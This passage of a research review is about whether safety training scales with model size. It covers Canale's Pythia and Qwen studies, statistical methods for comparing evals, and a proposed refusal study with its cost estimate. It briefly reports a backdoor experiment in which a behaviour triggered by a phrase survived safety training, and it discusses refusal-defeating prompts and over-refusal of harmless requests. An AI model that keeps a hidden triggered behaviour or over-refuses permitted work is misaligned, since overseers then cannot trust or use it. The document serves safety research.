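| Above 1.1 | Alignment debt |
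| Anywhere else | Undetermined |

Under this rule, an imprecise experiment doesn't count as evidence that size makes no difference. Canale's full protocol also requires a verdict to hold under two measures of burden and with two kinds of attacker, one fixed and one that grows with the model. Neither of his own studies met that standard, since both measured only effort to target and used fixed tests.

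### What the first measurements found

In the first study, Canale reanalysed Howe and colleagues' adversarial training of Pythia classifiers. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with accuracy on ordinary text within two points of its starting value. In the second, Canale trained seven Qwen 2.5 base models to correct three traits. Sycophancy meant choosing the answer that matched the opinion a user had just stated. Truthfulness meant rejecting false answers to questions that invite them. "Stated dispositions" covered answers about seeking power or wealth, survival and accepting correction.

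| Trait | Exponent | Interval used for the verdict | Compute for a model 144 times as large | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of Pythia spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 20 times | Scaling helps |
| Truthfulness, Qwen 2.5 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.8 times | Scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions, Qwen 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 11 times | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 83 times | Undetermined |

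The sycophancy result illustrates why researchers need several seeds. Canale had planned only one run at 72 billion parameters, and it needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples to reach the target, which looked like a sharp rise in the number of examples needed at the largest size. He then added two more runs, which needed only 128 to 256 examples, in line with the trend from the smaller models. With all three runs included, the exponent was 0.83, still undetermined.

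The truthfulness result depends heavily on each model's starting rate of false answers. Before any correction, that rate fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest. The target was 10%, so the largest model had very little left to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. Refusal could easily show the same effect, because base models differ widely in how often they refuse before safety training.

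The result for dispositions still held after that change of target, but the advantage of size came mostly from the smaller models. Among models with at least 3 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.71. Canale also repeated the experiment on five Qwen 3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponent was 0.30 and the conclusion was the same, but that conclusion depended on the smallest model, which lost too much capability during training to meet the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

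### Why small models can give the wrong trend

Canale proves that if a burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a trend fitted to small models underestimates the burden on larger ones. Suppose that some failures get harder to correct only slowly as models grow, and others in proportion to size. In made-up units, with $N$ in billions of parameters:

$$B(N) = 9N^{0.4} + N$$

The burden is 10 at 1 billion parameters and 32.6 at 10 billion. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.51 and predicts a burden of 106 at 100 billion, but the true burden is 157. The fit is too low because it mostly reflects the slower-growing failures, which made up nine-tenths of the burden in the smallest model.

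The error can also go the other way if some failures level off or disappear in larger models. A good fit across the tested sizes doesn't rule out either error, so researchers should keep the largest model out of the fit. In the Pythia study, the trend from the seven smaller sizes predicted the cost for the largest classifier within its margin of error, but that classifier has only 2.6 billion parameters.

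The exponent is also hard to estimate precisely. Canale calculates that a study of five sizes spread over a hundredfold range must measure the burden at each size to within about 11% to estimate the exponent to within 0.1. In the Pythia study, burdens scattered around the trend by a factor of about 1.8. With that much scatter, one run at each of five sizes would give a margin of error of roughly 0.5 on the exponent. Using more sizes or more seeds at each size reduces this error.

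### How much of this applies to refusal?

Neither study measured refusal by an assistant. During development, Canale tried a category of prompts written to defeat refusal, but he dropped it before registration. The Qwen models chose between two printed answers, and he scored the probabilities they gave to the letters A and B, so some of the correction may be adaptation to that format. The format also gave the models no way to refuse a harmless request, so he couldn't apply the limit on false refusals.

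The training also differed from preference-based harmlessness training. Canale trained each Qwen model towards a single target answer, without preference pairs, and updated only small low-rank adapters. Full training might scale differently. In the Pythia study, the recipe changed with size, from 60 rounds of adversarial training for the smallest classifier to 5 for the largest. The four smallest classifiers shared a recipe, and the 95% interval for them was −0.37 to 0.87.

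Canale is the only author, so replication by another group would be valuable. He makes no claim about whether safety gets relatively easier or harder in today's leading assistants. His procedure is more useful here than his exponents, because researchers could apply most of it to refusal.

### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Suppose researchers test two models on 100 harmful prompts each. Attacks succeed 4% of the time against the model trained with a new method and 9% against the one trained with plain DPO. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the uncertainty of such a difference. With attack success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ and $n$ prompts per model, the standard error is:

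$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{100} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{100}} \approx 0.035$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 7 points. The new method looks 5 points better, but the result is compatible with anything from 12 points better to 2 points worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference, the researchers would need about 380 prompts per model. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes this kind of calculation because common language test sets are often too small to detect the differences that papers report.

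Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt, which removes some of the noise caused by differences in prompt difficulty. Even then, the result in the example could still be due to chance. In the best case, the other model also failed on all four prompts that defeated the safer model, so the models differ on five prompts, all in the new method's favour. If each difference were equally likely to favour either model, all five would favour the same one 1 time in 16.

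Refusal tests often contain many versions of one request, such as translations or different attack wordings. These aren't independent. Suppose a test has 10 requests in 10 wordings each, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of prompts is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 18$$

Miller found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on a real test. Canale's sycophancy test had 2,000 items but only 55 underlying questions. When he accounted for this, the interval for the exponent widened from 0.52–1.27 to 0.30–1.49.

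Researchers can also sample several answers to each prompt, since a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to every prompt cuts the variance by a third, and adding more answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, so sampling more answers cannot replace testing more prompts.

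Even when papers report margins of error, those margins may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found typical reported standard errors to be 40 to 60% too small. It also describes a useful check, which is to compare two samples from the same model. If the test reports a difference between them, something is wrong with the test.

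Comparing many models also makes false positives more likely, because $K$ models make $K(K-1)/2$ pairs (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026). Ten models make 45 pairs, and if no models differed, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level on average. Researchers can correct for this, as Li did when comparing 20 preference methods, or specify in advance the few comparisons that matter.

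### A feasible study of refusal

A decisive study would start from base checkpoints, because instruction-tuned releases have already had an unknown amount of refusal training. It could use Qwen 2.5, which comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with Pythia as a second family. The Pythia models were all pretrained on the same data in the same order, which isolates the effect of size well, but they are old and comparatively weak. Qwen 2.5 is much more capable, but its sizes also differ in architecture and pretraining settings. Researchers should exclude any model that can't write a coherent answer, as long as at least five sizes remain in each family.

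Two families are too few to support a claim about families in general. The study could add one mid-sized model from each of six more families, which would take much less compute than six more sweeps. With eight families, a method could fail on one and the result would still be unlikely to be due to chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least seven gains out of eight would occur about 3.5% of the time.

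Researchers would first give every model the same SFT, including a few refusals so that preference training has something to reinforce. They would then train separate copies with plain DPO and with the method under test, on increasing amounts of preference data. If they keep the learning rate constant, as Canale did, they can save checkpoints during a single run to measure the effect of smaller amounts of data. Each condition needs at least three seeds, and preferably five for the smaller models.

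The target might be a violation rate of at most 5%, a false refusal rate of at most 10% and a loss of no more than two points on a general knowledge test. The researchers should publish these limits before training. They should also report how much data each model needs to halve its starting violation rate, in case some models begin close to the target.

The harmful test prompts should come from categories that are absent from the safety data. For example, models trained on prompts about fraud and weapons could be tested on stalking and poisoning. Otherwise, a low violation rate could mean only that the models learned to recognise particular topics. Canale found a similar gap when he trained models to show a hidden behaviour in response to a certain phrase. When the safety data included the phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size, but without the phrase, the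 behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

Each harmful prompt should also have a harmless partner with similar wording, such as a question about getting into a stranger's locked car and one about getting into your own. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* cites research suggesting that models often refuse harmless prompts because they overgeneralise from words or meanings associated with harm. Researchers could use these pairs to detect this problem and to compare how well models of different sizes distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as how cautious they are.

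The capability test should also count refusals separately from wrong answers. In *The Alignment Veto*, models with alignment training were more accurate than base models on the sensitive questions they did answer.

Researchers need to check the automatic judge at every model size. Suppose two models both answer 10% of harmful requests harmfully, but the judge detects 95% of violations in the large model's fluent answers and only 70% in the small model's muddled ones. Ignoring false alarms, the reported rates would be 9.5% and 7%, and the small model would look safer. Researchers could estimate the judge's errors from a few hundred human-graded answers per model and correct the reported rates. They should also repeat part of the test with an attacker whose size increases with the target's, to check whether a fixed attacker misses more failures in larger models.

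Finally, the researchers would set aside the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They would fit the trend to the smaller sizes, publish a predicted range for the largest, and only then train it. If the result fell outside the range, the method might still work at that size, but small runs wouldn't reliably predict how well it works.

### Why train with both a fixed and a retuned recipe?

With a fixed recipe, every model gets the same data, learning rate and other settings. This shows a developer what would happen if they copied the recipe to another model. But poor results caused by an unsuitable learning rate could be mistaken for a limit of the method, since results can depend heavily on that setting, as they did for Hu and colleagues.

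With a retuned recipe, researchers choose the settings separately for each model. This gives the method a fair chance on each one, but it can hide how sensitive the method is to its settings. It can also inflate the results, because the best of several noisy runs tends to look better than it is. Plain DPO should therefore get the same number of tuning runs, and researchers should choose settings using prompts that aren't in the final test.

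| Fixed recipe | Retuned recipe | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain persists | Gain persists | The method and its settings both carry over |
| Gain disappears | Gain persists | The method carries over, but its settings don't |
| Gain disappears | Gain disappears | The method doesn't carry over to that model |
| Gain persists | Gain disappears | The gain may have come from a poorly tuned baseline |

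A study with only one kind of recipe can't separate these cases.

The researchers would also need to predict the training settings for the held-out model. They could fit a rule for the learning rate to the smaller models and use it to set the value for the largest in advance. If the method worked only after a new search for settings at 72 billion parameters, a developer would have to include that search when estimating how much compute the method needs.

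### Would it cost too much?

Recent experiments suggest that a study like this doesn't require a large AI company's budget. Li's 240 or so training runs, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705. Canale's main set of 67 runs, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, took 68 GPU-hours. The computing for his whole project, including development and the Qwen 3 replication, cost about $360.

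A refusal study would cost more, because DPO has to process two full answers per pair and the models have to write their test answers in full. For a rough estimate, take 10,000 pairs of about 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. DPO takes about 8 operations per parameter per token, 6 to train the policy and 2 to run the reference model:

$$8 \times (72 \times 10^9) \times 10^7 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

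A modern GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 4 hours for this, and about 7 hours for all seven Qwen sizes together. Running two methods with two recipes and three seeds would take 12 sweeps of the seven sizes, or roughly 90 GPU-hours. Tuning, the other families, testing and ordinary inefficiency would add a lot. In Canale's study, testing alone took 45 to 71% of the GPU time for models of 3 billion parameters or more. But even ten times the estimate would cost about $2,700 at the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumed.

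Human grading could cost as much as the computing. If two people each graded 200 answers from each of 12 models, at a minute per answer, the work would take 80 person-hours. Researchers with less money could use low-rank adapters for the largest models and check at smaller sizes that full training gives similar results. They could also drop some of the additional model families. Dropping the false refusal tests or the repeated seeds would save money, but it would leave the doubts that make most existing comparisons hard to interpret.
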